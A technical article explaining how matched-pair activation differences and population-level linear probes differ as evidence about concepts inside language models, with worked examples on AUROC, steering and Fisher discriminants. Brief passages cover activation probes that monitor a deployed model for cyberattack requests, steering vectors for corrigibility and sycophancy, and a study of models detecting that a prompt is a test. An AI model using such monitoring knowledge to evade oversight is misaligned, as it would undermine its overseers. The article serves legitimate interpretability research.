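# Matched-Pair Differences and Population Separability as Evidence About Model Representations

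## Activations, matched pairs and classifiers

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers before it produces any words. Researchers who want to know whether a model represents a concept, such as truth or harmful intent, look for a trace of it in those numbers, usually in one of two ways. Some take two inputs that differ only in the concept and subtract one set of numbers from the other. Others collect many varied inputs, with and without the concept, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Both methods usually produce a direction in the model's internal space, so researchers can easily mistake success with one for success with the other.

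A small invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Ten questions each have a true answer and a false answer, and some procedure gives every answer a score:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | 0 | 11 | 22 | 33 | 44 | 55 | 66 | 77 | 88 | 99 |
| True answer | 1 | 12 | 23 | 34 | 45 | 56 | 67 | 78 | 89 | 100 |

Every true answer scores one point above the false answer to the same question, so comparing the two scores always identifies the true one. It is hard to tell from a single score whether an answer is true, because the score depends mostly on the question. For example, 55 belongs to a false answer, 56 to a true one and 66 to another false one. If every answer above a chosen cut-off is labelled true, the best cut-off labels 11 of the 20 answers correctly, while random guessing would average 10.

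### From an activation to a score

Scores like these are computed from a model's activations by simple arithmetic. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the surrounding text to compute an update for every vector and adds the update to that vector. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. An activation has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, a model used for many of the experiments in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). A sentence yields one activation for every layer and token, so researchers have to choose which to use. Many choose a middle layer and use either the last token's activation or an average over tokens.

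An activation with 1,600 entries is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, and an activation's score along it is their dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. In two dimensions, along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) scores 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and the activation (7, 1) scores 4.2 + 0.8 = 5. The two points are well apart but score the same because the difference between them is perpendicular to the direction, and perpendicular differences don't change the dot product. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) decomposes any activation into a part along the direction, whose signed length is the score, and a perpendicular part.

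Two consequences matter later. Write u for the direction, and a⁺ and a⁻ for the activations of an input with the concept and one without it. Then

u · (a⁺ − a⁻) = u · a⁺ − u · a⁻,

so it makes no difference whether a researcher subtracts the activations first and scores the result, or scores each activation and subtracts the scores. And because u has length one, adding c times u to an activation raises its score by exactly c.

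None of this guarantees that a concept corresponds to a direction. Braun reviews the evidence and concludes that some features correspond approximately to directions over a useful range, but that the claim that all features do is "almost certainly false".

### Subtracting within matched pairs

A matched pair, or minimal pair, is a pair of inputs that differ in one attribute and are otherwise as alike as the designer could make them. Subtracting one input's activation from the other's gives the pair's difference vector. Anything that contributes equally to both activations cancels out.

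Subtracting one representation from another goes back to word vectors, an older technique in which a network learns one fixed vector for each word. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, noticed that *apple* minus *apples* was close to *car* minus *cars*, and that King − Man + Woman was close to Queen. They built a test of 8,000 grammatical analogies (*good* is to *better* as *rough* is to what?). For each analogy, they computed where the answer's vector should lie and chose the word whose vector was nearest in angle. Their best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, while guessing would succeed a small fraction of a percent of the time.

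That success had more than one possible cause. If all country names sit in one region of the space and all capitals in another, then every step from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, even if nothing ties France to Paris in particular. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, shuffled the partners, so that France was paired with Beijing and China with Paris, and checked whether the true pairs' differences were more parallel than the shuffled ones. They concluded that the gap between regions may explain part of the success on analogies, but that several standard sets of word vectors also showed the pair-by-pair regularity.

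Carefully matched pairs come from linguistics. "The cats annoy Tim" is grammatical and "The cats annoys Tim" is not, and the sentences have no other substantial difference. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, generated 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs and counted how often a language model gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability. GPT-2 did so for 81.5% of pairs, compared with 88.6% for individual people making the same choice. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) explains that the probabilities of two minimally different sentences can be compared directly, but the probability of a single sentence can't measure its acceptability without some normalization, because length and rare words also lower it.

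Later work moved both ideas inside the model. Turner and colleagues fed a model the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and used the result to influence what the model wrote. One pair makes for a noisy estimate, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds. Each of their pairs repeats one multiple-choice question and ends in a different answer letter, one for the behaviour of interest and one for its opposite. Their vector is the mean difference,

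v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻),

where N is the number of pairs and the sum runs over them. Even this tight design leaves something uncontrolled, because one member ends in "A" and the other in "B", and the activations always cluster by letter as well. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, brought the linguists' own material to the method: they computed activation differences for 150,000 minimal pairs in more than 100 models and measured how similar the differences were to one another.

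### Training a probe across varied inputs

The second design doesn't require matched pairs. A researcher gathers labelled inputs, runs them through the model, stores the activations and trains a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from them. A linear probe has a weight for each entry of the activation, plus a constant, and training adjusts these so that inputs with the concept score high and the rest score low. The weights can be rescaled to length one and treated like any other direction.

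Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the approach to 2015, when Köhn and Gupta and colleagues separately trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Others soon did the same with the internal states of translation systems. For image networks, Alain and Bengio introduced the "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with a linear boundary from one layer to the next. Probes were attractive because nobody knew what the learned vectors contained, and a probe could at least test for simple properties. Belinkov warns that a successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the label, but not whether the model uses it.

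Researchers cannot tell from the vector alone which design produced it. They can subtract the average activation of a thousand unrelated false statements from that of a thousand unrelated true ones and use the result as a probe. If the inputs are complete pairs, the same subtraction gives exactly the average difference vector. The designs differ in how researchers choose the inputs and, even more, in how they evaluate the result.

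### Two ways of grading the same scores

Paired accuracy is the share of matched pairs in which the member with the concept scores higher than its partner. In the table above, that is ten out of ten, or 100%. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of fifty.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the pairing. It is the chance that a randomly chosen input with the concept scores above a randomly chosen input without it, and it runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of true answers above it against the share of false answers above it. The ten questions give 100 comparisons between a true answer and a false one. The true answer to question 1 outscores one false answer, its own partner. The true answer to question 2 outscores two, and so on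 up to ten. The true answer therefore scores higher in 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 comparisons, which gives an AUROC of 0.55. Ten of those 55 are the matched comparisons. The other 90 comparisons split 45 to 45, so the score does no better than chance when the two answers come from different questions. Both figures describe this one score, and a different direction through the same activations might do better.

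Real data show a milder version of the same effect. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) used the probability a model gives to a sentence as the score. The two models tested gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80% of minimal pairs. When all the sentences were pooled and the pairing ignored, the AUROC never exceeded 0.75, even after correcting for length and word frequency. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge" because people write "moon" more often than "moons".

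Leivada and colleagues argued that if probability reveals a model's grasp of grammar, some threshold on it should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They added that a model that needs matched pairs to tell the two apart already differs from people, who can judge a sentence by itself. Hu and colleagues reply that a sentence's probability reflects its message as well as its grammar, so the two groups should overlap when sentences are pooled across pairs, even if the model is sensitive to grammar. This is a sound defence of matched pairs, but it also implies that raw probability is a poor detector of bad grammar in individual sentences.

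Word vectors show the reverse mismatch, in which two groups are separable but the differences between matched pairs barely align. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues, 2020) examined 19 sets of word vectors and found that the differences between related words were close to perpendicular to one another. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.05 and 0.11, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. A linear boundary could still separate the starting words from their targets, such as countries from capitals, and in all 19 sets the direction perpendicular to that boundary located the right target better than the averaged difference did. A researcher who looked only at pairs would have called the relation irregular. However, a cosine of 0.1 still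 allows a weak common shift, so the result does not show separation with no shift at all.

### Steering and monitoring

People want such directions mainly for reading representations, including for monitoring, and for controlling them. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which surveyed and named much of this work, divides the field the same way.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues add their mean difference, multiplied by a chosen positive or negative number, at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction or modification) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 over 50 held-out questions, and subtracting it lowered the average to 0.45. On the same kind of test, adding the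 sycophancy vector did not raise the average probability of the sycophantic answer, which went from 0.63 to 0.60.

Monitoring means scoring activations during use to flag inputs or outputs that have some property. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. If a request's score exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene before the model continues its answer. Because the model computes its activations anyway, running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model do the same check. Google has deployed probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini. Detection is hard because attackers' requests closely resemble those that people who defend computer systems make in their ordinary work, and each request arrives without a matched harmless request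 to compare it with.

The same vector is often used for both probing and steering. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models detect that a prompt is a test, builds a vector from 16 pairs of prompts. The study scales the vector to length one to use it as a probe, measuring its AUROC on held-out prompts, and rescales it to the typical size of an activation for steering.

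A direction that classifies activations well does not necessarily work for steering. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied six models that write code by repeatedly filling in a partly masked text. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activation of programs that failed their tests from the average of those that passed. They then measured how often a passing attempt scored higher along this direction than a failing attempt at the same problem. This measure, which extends paired accuracy to groups of several attempts, reached between about 0.68 and 0.82 at each model's best layer. When they steered one of the models with the direction, its pass rate fell from 0.433 to 0.388 with a push toward "passing" and to 0.298 with a push toward "failing". Random vectors of the same size left it at 0.429 on average. The larger drops show that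 the direction affects something the model needs for writing code, even though adding it did not raise the pass rate.

The two roles are also related. Across 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, Braun found that steering was more reliable where the difference vectors pointed in similar directions and where the two groups of activations were further apart along the steering direction.

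The ten questions show some limits on what a result from one design implies about the other, about monitoring and about steering. The score gets every pair right, but a monitor that relied on it would be useless. The table also doesn't show what the model would do if an engineer added one point, or fifty, to its activations.

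## What matched differences show

A single difference vector mixes the effect of the concept with everything else that changed between two inputs, so researchers collect many pairs and summarise their differences. Write dᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻ for the difference vector of pair i and d̄ for the mean difference over all N pairs. Dividing d̄ by its length gives a direction u. The dot product sᵢ = u · dᵢ is the pair's shift, meaning how much higher the member with the concept scores than its partner. Other summaries describe how closely the individual pairs follow u:

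- The cosine of a difference with the mean is sᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖, where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of dᵢ. It is negative when the difference points against u.
- Paired accuracy is the share of pairs with sᵢ > 0.
- The paired effect size is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts.

Here are three invented pairs in two dimensions:

| Pair | Without the concept | With the concept | Difference |
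|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (10, 5) | (13, 3) | (3, −2) |
| 3 | (20, 1) | (24, 2) | (4, 1) |

The mean difference is (3, 0), so u is (1, 0) and the shifts are 2, 3 and 4. All three shifts are positive, so paired accuracy is 100%. Their average is 3 and their standard deviation is 1, so the effect size is 3. The cosines between each pair's difference and the mean difference are 0.89, 0.83 and 0.97.

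In a space with thousands of dimensions, the cosine can be low even when paired accuracy and the effect size are high. Suppose every difference consists of one unit along u plus ten units in a perpendicular direction that changes from pair to pair. Each difference then has a cosine of about 0.1 with u, yet paired accuracy is 100% and the shift along u is the same for every pair. The perpendicular changes lower the cosine but don't affect paired accuracy or the effect size, so a low cosine is weak evidence against a common shift.

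Small samples inflate the cosine because each difference is included in the mean it is compared with. Fournier and colleagues showed that if every difference is first scaled to length one, the average cosine with the mean is √(1/N + c(N − 1)/N), where c is the average cosine between the differences from two distinct pairs. Even when c is zero, the average is 0.14 for fifty pairs and 0.58 for three, so the cosines in the example are less impressive than they look. Researchers can avoid this inflation by comparing the pairs' differences directly with one another, or by computing u from some pairs and scoring others. Paired accuracy and the effect size also need held-out pairs, for the same reason.

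### What pairing changes

It takes only two lines to prove that, on complete pairs, the mean difference equals the difference between the two class means:

Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) = Σ aᵢ⁺ − Σ aᵢ⁻, because the order of addition doesn't matter;

dividing by N gives d̄ = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it).

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on who was whose partner. As Braun points out, the vector is insensitive to how the activations are paired, but the cosines are not. The example shows this if each activation with the concept takes the wrong partner, so that (2, 1) goes with (10, 5), (13, 3) with (20, 1), and (24, 2) with (0, 0):

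| | True partners | Wrong partners |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Cosines with the mean | 0.89, 0.83, 0.97 | −0.89, −0.96, 1.00 |
| Paired accuracy | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Paired effect size | 3.0 | 0.16 |

Pairing still matters indirectly for the vector, because it balances the content. If the true statements in a dataset are mostly about cities and the false ones mostly about animals, the difference of means contains a city-versus-animal component. Complete pairs put the same topics on both sides. The balance is lost if a researcher discards one member of a pair and keeps the other.

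Subtraction removes, among other things, components common to almost all text. For the LessWrong post *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, then listed the vocabulary words closest to each average. All three lists began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive", because a large component shared by all activations dominated the averages. After ojorgensen subtracted the overall average, the fantasy list began with "Elven" and the science-fiction list with "cosmic". The sports list still contained words such as "swirling" and "clenched" until ojorgensen instead subtracted the average of stories in several genres, which brought up "applause", "spectators" and "scoreboard". The result therefore depends on what is subtracted. The vector for "Love" minus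 "Hate" may contain less hate as well as more love, and how much each contributes can't be determined from the difference alone.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Along u, the variance of the shifts is

Var(u · a⁺) + Var(u · a⁻) − 2 Cov(u · a⁺, u · a⁻),

which in the example is 121 + 100 − 220 = 1. The covariance is large because both members of a pair share a content offset, and subtraction cancels it. The standard error of the average shift is therefore about 0.6. Six unrelated inputs with the same spread would give a standard error of about 8.6, and a shift of 3 would be lost in the noise.

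### Averages and principal components

Principal component analysis is an alternative to averaging for turning a set of differences into one direction. *Representation Engineering* scales the differences between paired activations to a common length and takes their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method uses the labels to decide which sign corresponds to the concept.

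Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compare taking the first principal component of the differences with averaging them and with training a classifier. They begin with an ideal case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector v. The mean difference recovers v. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the mean from the data, which here leaves only zeros. No direction then has more variance than any other, so the first component is undefined.

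The three-pair example is a less extreme case. Subtracting the mean (3, 0) from the differences leaves (−1, 1), (0, −2) and (1, 1), which vary most along the vertical axis, so the first principal component is (0, 1). This is perpendicular to the shift that all three pairs share.

Centring causes this problem. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026), a study of image changes that flip a model's answers, skips centring so that the shared shift contributes to the result. In the example, this gives (1, 0), the same direction as the mean. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) reverses half of the differences before the analysis. In Im and Li's ideal case, half the vectors would then be v and half −v, so their average would be zero and all their variance would lie along v. The study then sets the sign so that the result points from slow to fast thinking.

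Im and Li also prove that adding the mean difference to every activation without the concept brings those activations closer to their partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. This is the familiar fact that an average minimises squared error, so it holds for any set of pairs, even if their differences don't agree at all. It doesn't establish that the vector changes a model's behaviour.

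Im and Li tested behaviour separately, on seven sets of multiple-choice questions with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering with the mean difference gave the highest average probability of the intended answer on all seven. For corrigibility, the figures were 86% with the mean difference, 79% with the classifier's direction and 64% with the principal component. On open-ended questions, the mean difference did best on four behaviours and the classifier on the other three. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because the vectors also differed in length. Im and Li scaled the principal component to length one and the classifier's vector to the spread of the data along it, then tried multipliers up to 3 for every method. They note that the classifier found a similar direction but a much shorter vector, so some of the mean difference's advantage may have come from its greater length.

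### From a shared shift to a claim about the attribute

Even if nearly all pairs shift the same way, a researcher needs three premises to conclude that the model represents the attribute by that shift: the members of each pair differ only in the attribute, the shift reflects the attribute and not the words that express it, and the shift recurs on new content. Any of these premises can be false even when paired accuracy is 100%.

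The prompts in a matched pair rarely differ in only one way. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds contrasting prompts automatically, lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and framing as common unintended differences. In multiple-choice pairs, for example, the two prompts end in different answer letters. If B always marks the behaviour of interest, every pair's difference is v + ℓ, where v is the effect of the behaviour and ℓ is the effect of writing B instead of A. The differences are then identical across pairs, but no statistic computed from them can separate v from ℓ.

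The usual remedy is to let B mark the behaviour in half the pairs and A in the other half. The differences are then v + ℓ and v − ℓ, and their mean is v. The letter still lowers each difference's cosine with the mean, to 0.71 if v and ℓ are perpendicular and equally long, even though every pair shifts by the same amount along v. Centred principal component analysis returns ℓ instead of v, because the differences vary only along ℓ. This could explain why Im and Li found that the two groups of activations in the corrigibility data differed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component.

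When matched statements differ by a negation, the shift between them may reflect the wording rather than the attribute being studied. For example, a researcher might turn a true statement into a false one by inserting "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found a consistent "not" direction in early layers that separates a phrase from its negation, so the differences across such pairs could agree before the model has computed whether either statement is true.

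"Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is in Peru" differ in truth, but also in whether the city and country belong together. Only negated statements separate the two, since "Oslo is not in Peru" is true even though the city and country don't belong together. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained a probe on simple statements and applied it to negated ones. In two base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, the probe reversed true and false, with a true-minus-false gap of −1.28 standard deviations for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure gave gaps of +0.69 and +3.05. The direction found in the base models had evidently tracked whether the city and country matched, regardless of negation. Probes could still decode the truth of every negated statement in these models, so the information was present, but not along the direction found from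 simple statements.

The results depend on layer depth as well as training. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured the shares of truth-related variance along a direction that reverses under negation and along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction had a share of about 0.38 and the other about 0.1. By the middle layers, the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share.

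A better design crosses the two factors. The affirmative difference is the activation of "Oslo is in Norway" minus that of "Oslo is in Peru". The negated difference is the activation of "Oslo is not in Peru" minus that of "Oslo is not in Norway". Both differences run from false to true, and the word "not" cancels because it appears in both sentences of a pair or in neither. The two differences point the same way if the shift reflects truth, and in opposite directions if it reflects the match between city and country.

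A changed system prompt, the instruction that precedes a user's message, is harder to control. Many researchers create pairs by asking the same question after an instruction that encourages a behaviour and after one that discourages it. If all pairs use the same two instructions, their wording adds the same component to every difference. The differences will then agree closely, and testing on new questions won't reveal that the wording contributes to this agreement, because the instructions stay the same. The same objection applies to directions meant to capture whether a model is being tested.

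*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the prompt format can affect a vector. The researchers built vectors for 36 behaviours using seven formats, which varied in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or a filled-in answer. Cosines between vectors for the same behaviour, built from the same questions, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. All seven formats had similar average steering effects, so each vector probably contained something relevant to the behaviour, but where the cosines were lowest, most of a vector came from its format. Paraphrasing the instructions is therefore a more informative check than adding questions.

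The same study shows why a stable mean is poor evidence that a shift recurs. Vectors for one behaviour varied widely when computed from 5 to 30 randomly drawn samples, but with 200 to 500 samples, repeated draws gave vectors with cosines above 0.99. This happens even when individual pairs disagree, because the average of widely scattered differences also stabilizes as the sample grows. The samples also came from the same dataset, so the result doesn't show whether the shift recurs on new content. Testing that requires scoring individual pairs from other topics or sources along a direction computed without them.

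### Random differences and random signs

Neither a cosine nor a paired accuracy has an obvious passing mark, so researchers compare it with what meaningless pairs would give. One baseline subtracts the representations of randomly chosen, unmatched inputs, and the result depends heavily on where those inputs come from. Fournier and colleagues computed the average cosine between the differences of word pairs in a standard set of word vectors. For encyclopedic relations, such as country and capital, the average was 0.198 for true pairs and 0.000 for words drawn entirely at random. But it was 0.170 when the researchers shuffled partners within each relation, and 0.260, higher than for the true pairs, when they matched the starting words of one encyclopedic relation with the end words of another. The gap between true and shuffled pairs was much larger for grammatical endings, which averaged 0.295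 for true pairs and 0.111 for shuffled ones.

Random pairs can also have an average score other than zero. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) studied output vectors, the fixed vectors a model uses to score each possible next token. It measured how far the differences between these vectors concentrate in the directions where the vectors vary most. On its scale, 1,000 random token pairs averaged about −0.10 and concept pairs about +0.07. Comparing the concept pairs with zero instead of with the random pairs would have made them seem less unusual than they were.

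The other baseline keeps the pairs but flips the sign of each difference at random, as if a coin toss had decided which member had the concept. If the label makes no systematic difference, the observed mean should not be longer than the means of the flipped sets. The three example pairs have eight possible sign patterns. The observed pattern and its complete reversal both give a mean of length 3.0, while the other six give lengths of 1.8, 1.7 or 0.7. Two of the eight patterns match the observed length, so the p-value is 0.25. Even perfect agreement among three pairs is therefore weak evidence, whereas ten pairs could bring the p-value down to 2 in 1,024.

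Sign flips work well for testing the length of the mean difference but badly for testing its direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found this in *SteerCheck* while testing whether a steering vector had a specific effect. They made comparison vectors by flipping the signs of the differences, averaging them, and rescaling the result. A quarter of these supposedly random vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.577, compared with 0.014 for directions drawn uniformly from the whole space.

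The reason is simple to see when all the differences are nearly parallel. Flipping half of them makes the average short, but it still lies close to the original line, and rescaling restores its length. More generally, a flipped average has a component along u of typical size √(mean sᵢ²)/√N and a typical length of √(mean ‖dᵢ‖²)/√N. The √N cancels in the ratio, so the spread of the cosines is approximately

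A = √(mean sᵢ²) / √(mean ‖dᵢ‖²),

and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce it. In the three-pair example A is 0.91. Luo and colleagues calculated 0.606 for their vector, close to the measured 0.577, and found that the formula tracked the simulated spread well across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. Four of their 320 flipped vectors had a larger steering effect than the original, and all four had cosines above 0.80 with it. These four are poor evidence that unrelated directions work equally well.

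The sign-flip test also assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the concept made no difference, either member of a pair could equally well have carried the label. This assumption fails if a particular answer letter always accompanies the concept. The test would then correctly detect a highly significant shift, but the letter could account for all of it. Luo and colleagues didn't vary the order of the answers in their pairs, so their data can't show whether order affected the result.

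### Word pairs in two languages and minimal pairs in grammar

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, used random differences to study how three models represent languages. They took translations among eight Germanic and Romance languages, which gave 28 language pairs, and subtracted one word's output vector from the other's in each translation. They averaged these differences for each language pair and scored each translation along a direction computed without that translation. The scoring also corrects for how output vectors vary across the vocabulary.

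In Qwen3-4B, differences between random words averaged close to zero, while most translation pairs shifted in the expected direction. Male-to-female word pairs, included for comparison, separated cleanly from the random baseline. Most language pairs separated partly, and the separation was weaker for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. Because the baseline used words from anywhere in the vocabulary, the result doesn't show that a word's own translation matters. Shuffling the translations would leave the mean difference unchanged. This is a minor weakness for this question, because a word's language doesn't depend on its partner.

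The directions also carried over from words to running text. Random passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia separated along directions that involved either language, but also to some extent along the direction from Italian to Portuguese. Directions involving German overlapped with a direction for capital letters, as expected, since German capitalises its nouns. Marinov and colleagues therefore treat translation as only an approximate case of changing the language and nothing else.

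Zhou and colleagues measured how similar difference vectors are across pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On average across 104 models, the vectors were much more similar within one grammatical phenomenon than between phenomena. This gap roughly halved when they grouped the phenomena into broader categories, and halved again when they grouped them into whole fields such as syntax and semantics. The difference vectors are therefore mostly specific to a kind of error, which is evidence against a single direction for grammaticality. Some phenomena that textbooks classify separately also had similar vectors, such as certain rules for reflexive pronouns and agreement between a pronoun and its noun.

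Context had a weaker influence, as the similarity between two difference vectors rose only slightly with the similarity in meaning between the sentences. For example, the pairs "Stephanie imagined that Omar respected her/herself" and "Beth thinks that Ronald hates her/herself" differ in meaning, but their difference vectors had a cosine above 0.6. This similarity seems to reflect a shared grammatical shift, but both pairs also replace "her" with "herself", which could account for much of it. Other pairs, such as "These children were stunned/come here", change more than the grammar.

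Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied the same English material using individual entries of the activations, which they call units. For each of 67 phenomena, they selected the 1% of units whose size differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Repeating the selection on two separate halves of the pairs gave largely the same units, with overlaps between 63% and 95%. When they gave random labels to grammatical sentences, the overlap was 1%. Their statistic compares the two groups without using the pairing and ignores whether an entry is positive or negative, so it measures which units respond consistently but can't establish a common direction.

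They also found overlap between different kinds of agreement. Subject-verb, determiner-noun and pronoun-antecedent agreement involve different edits, yet the average overlap between these categories ranged from 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% for phenomena unrelated to agreement. Sentences for a single phenomenon often come from the same template, so this overlap is better evidence for something beyond shared wording than high similarity within one phenomenon.

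Comparing across languages removes almost all shared wording. Zhou and colleagues compared difference vectors in Llama 3.1 8B for three groups of phenomena that exist in both English and Chinese. Each English group was most similar to its Chinese counterpart, but the highest average cosine was 0.049. For polarity items, words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context, the cosine with the Chinese counterpart was 0.01783, and the next highest was 0.01780. Cosines this small are consistent with a weak shift common to both languages, but that shift would be a minor part of what changes when a sentence in either language breaks the rule.

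## What separation across a population shows

Without partners to compare, a probe has to tell two groups of activations apart across varied inputs. Researchers describe success at this by calling the groups separable, a word that can mean any of three things:

- One given direction, such as the mean difference, separates the groups.
- The best linear rule separates them, whichever direction that turns out to be.
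- Some rule separates them, however complicated.

Each claim implies the ones below it but not the ones above. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tested all three in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They had small models answer trivia questions, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained probes to detect whether the added word was right. For Gemma-2-2b-it, the AUROC on validation questions was 0.66 along the mean difference, 0.77 for the best linear probe and 0.81 for a small neural network, each at its best layer.

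The neural network's lead is hard to interpret. Suppose one entry of the activation is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and another is +1 when the added word is "True" and −1 when it is "False". The added word is then right at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and wrong at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Projecting these four points onto any direction gives an AUROC of 0.5, but the product of the two entries is +1 when the word is right and −1 when it is wrong. A network that learned to multiply them would make a comparison that the language model may never make. Bhandari and colleagues leave open whether their network does this.

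Taken literally, the third claim is almost trivial. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes the mild assumption that no two texts produce exactly the same activation. An unlimited rule could then recover the text from the activation and work out the label from the text. Separability by any rule is therefore mostly a fact about the text. In practice, a more flexible rule doesn't always do better. *PoolBench* (2026) found that linear and neural-network probes both did nearly perfectly on easy concepts and both stayed near chance on hard ones.

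### The Fisher discriminant

The usual candidate for the best linear rule is the Fisher discriminant,

w = Σ⁻¹ d̄,

where d̄ is the mean difference and Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much the entries vary, and vary together, among inputs of the same class. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which inputs of the same class already differ a lot.

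For example, suppose the class means differ by (3, 3). Within each class, the first entry has a standard deviation of 10, the second has a standard deviation of 1, and the two vary independently. The class means are 4.2 apart along the mean difference, but the scores within each class have a standard deviation of 7.1. The Fisher discriminant divides each entry of the mean difference by its variance, which gives (0.03, 3). This direction depends almost entirely on the second entry, and the class means are three standard deviations apart along it.

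For two bell-shaped groups with equal spread, whose averages lie δ standard deviations apart,

AUROC = Φ(δ/√2),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. In the example, the correction raises the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.98.

When entries vary together, the discriminant can also give weight to an entry whose average is the same in both classes, because subtracting it cancels noise in another entry. When Bhandari and colleagues ignored the correlations between entries in real activations, validation AUROCs fell from between 0.61 and 0.77 to between 0.52 and 0.65.

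In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the mean difference with the best corrected direction in three models, using true and false answers to questions and positive and negative reviews. On held-out data, the AUROC was 0.60 to 0.89 along the mean difference and 0.96 to 0.98 along the corrected direction. A weak result along the mean difference is therefore poor evidence that the label can't be read linearly.

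Most researchers train probes by logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to predict the probability of the label without estimating Σ. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant approach the same direction as the amount of data grows, but they can differ when data are limited. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports AUROCs averaged over three models and three datasets of factual and hallucinated text. The average was 0.834 along the mean difference, 0.920 for a Fisher discriminant with a stabilised covariance estimate, and 0.952 for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

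Lee and colleagues also removed the direction of the mean difference from the activations, and detection fell to 0.499. This fall was close to guaranteed, because removing that direction gives the two classes the same mean, and a linear probe then has no average gap to use. The result is therefore weak evidence for their claim that a single direction dominates the signal. In the two-entry example, removing the direction of (3, 3) would also reduce the AUROC to 0.5, although the second entry alone gave 0.98.

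### Perfect separation in many dimensions

A linear probe on GPT-2-XL has 1,600 weights and a constant, so training can adjust 1,601 numbers. Requiring the probe to output exactly +1 or −1 for each training input sets one linear equation per input. With 1,601 inputs or fewer, and barring special coincidences among their activations, these equations have a solution for every possible set of labels, including labels chosen by coin toss. Perfect separation of a training set this small is therefore no evidence about the concept.

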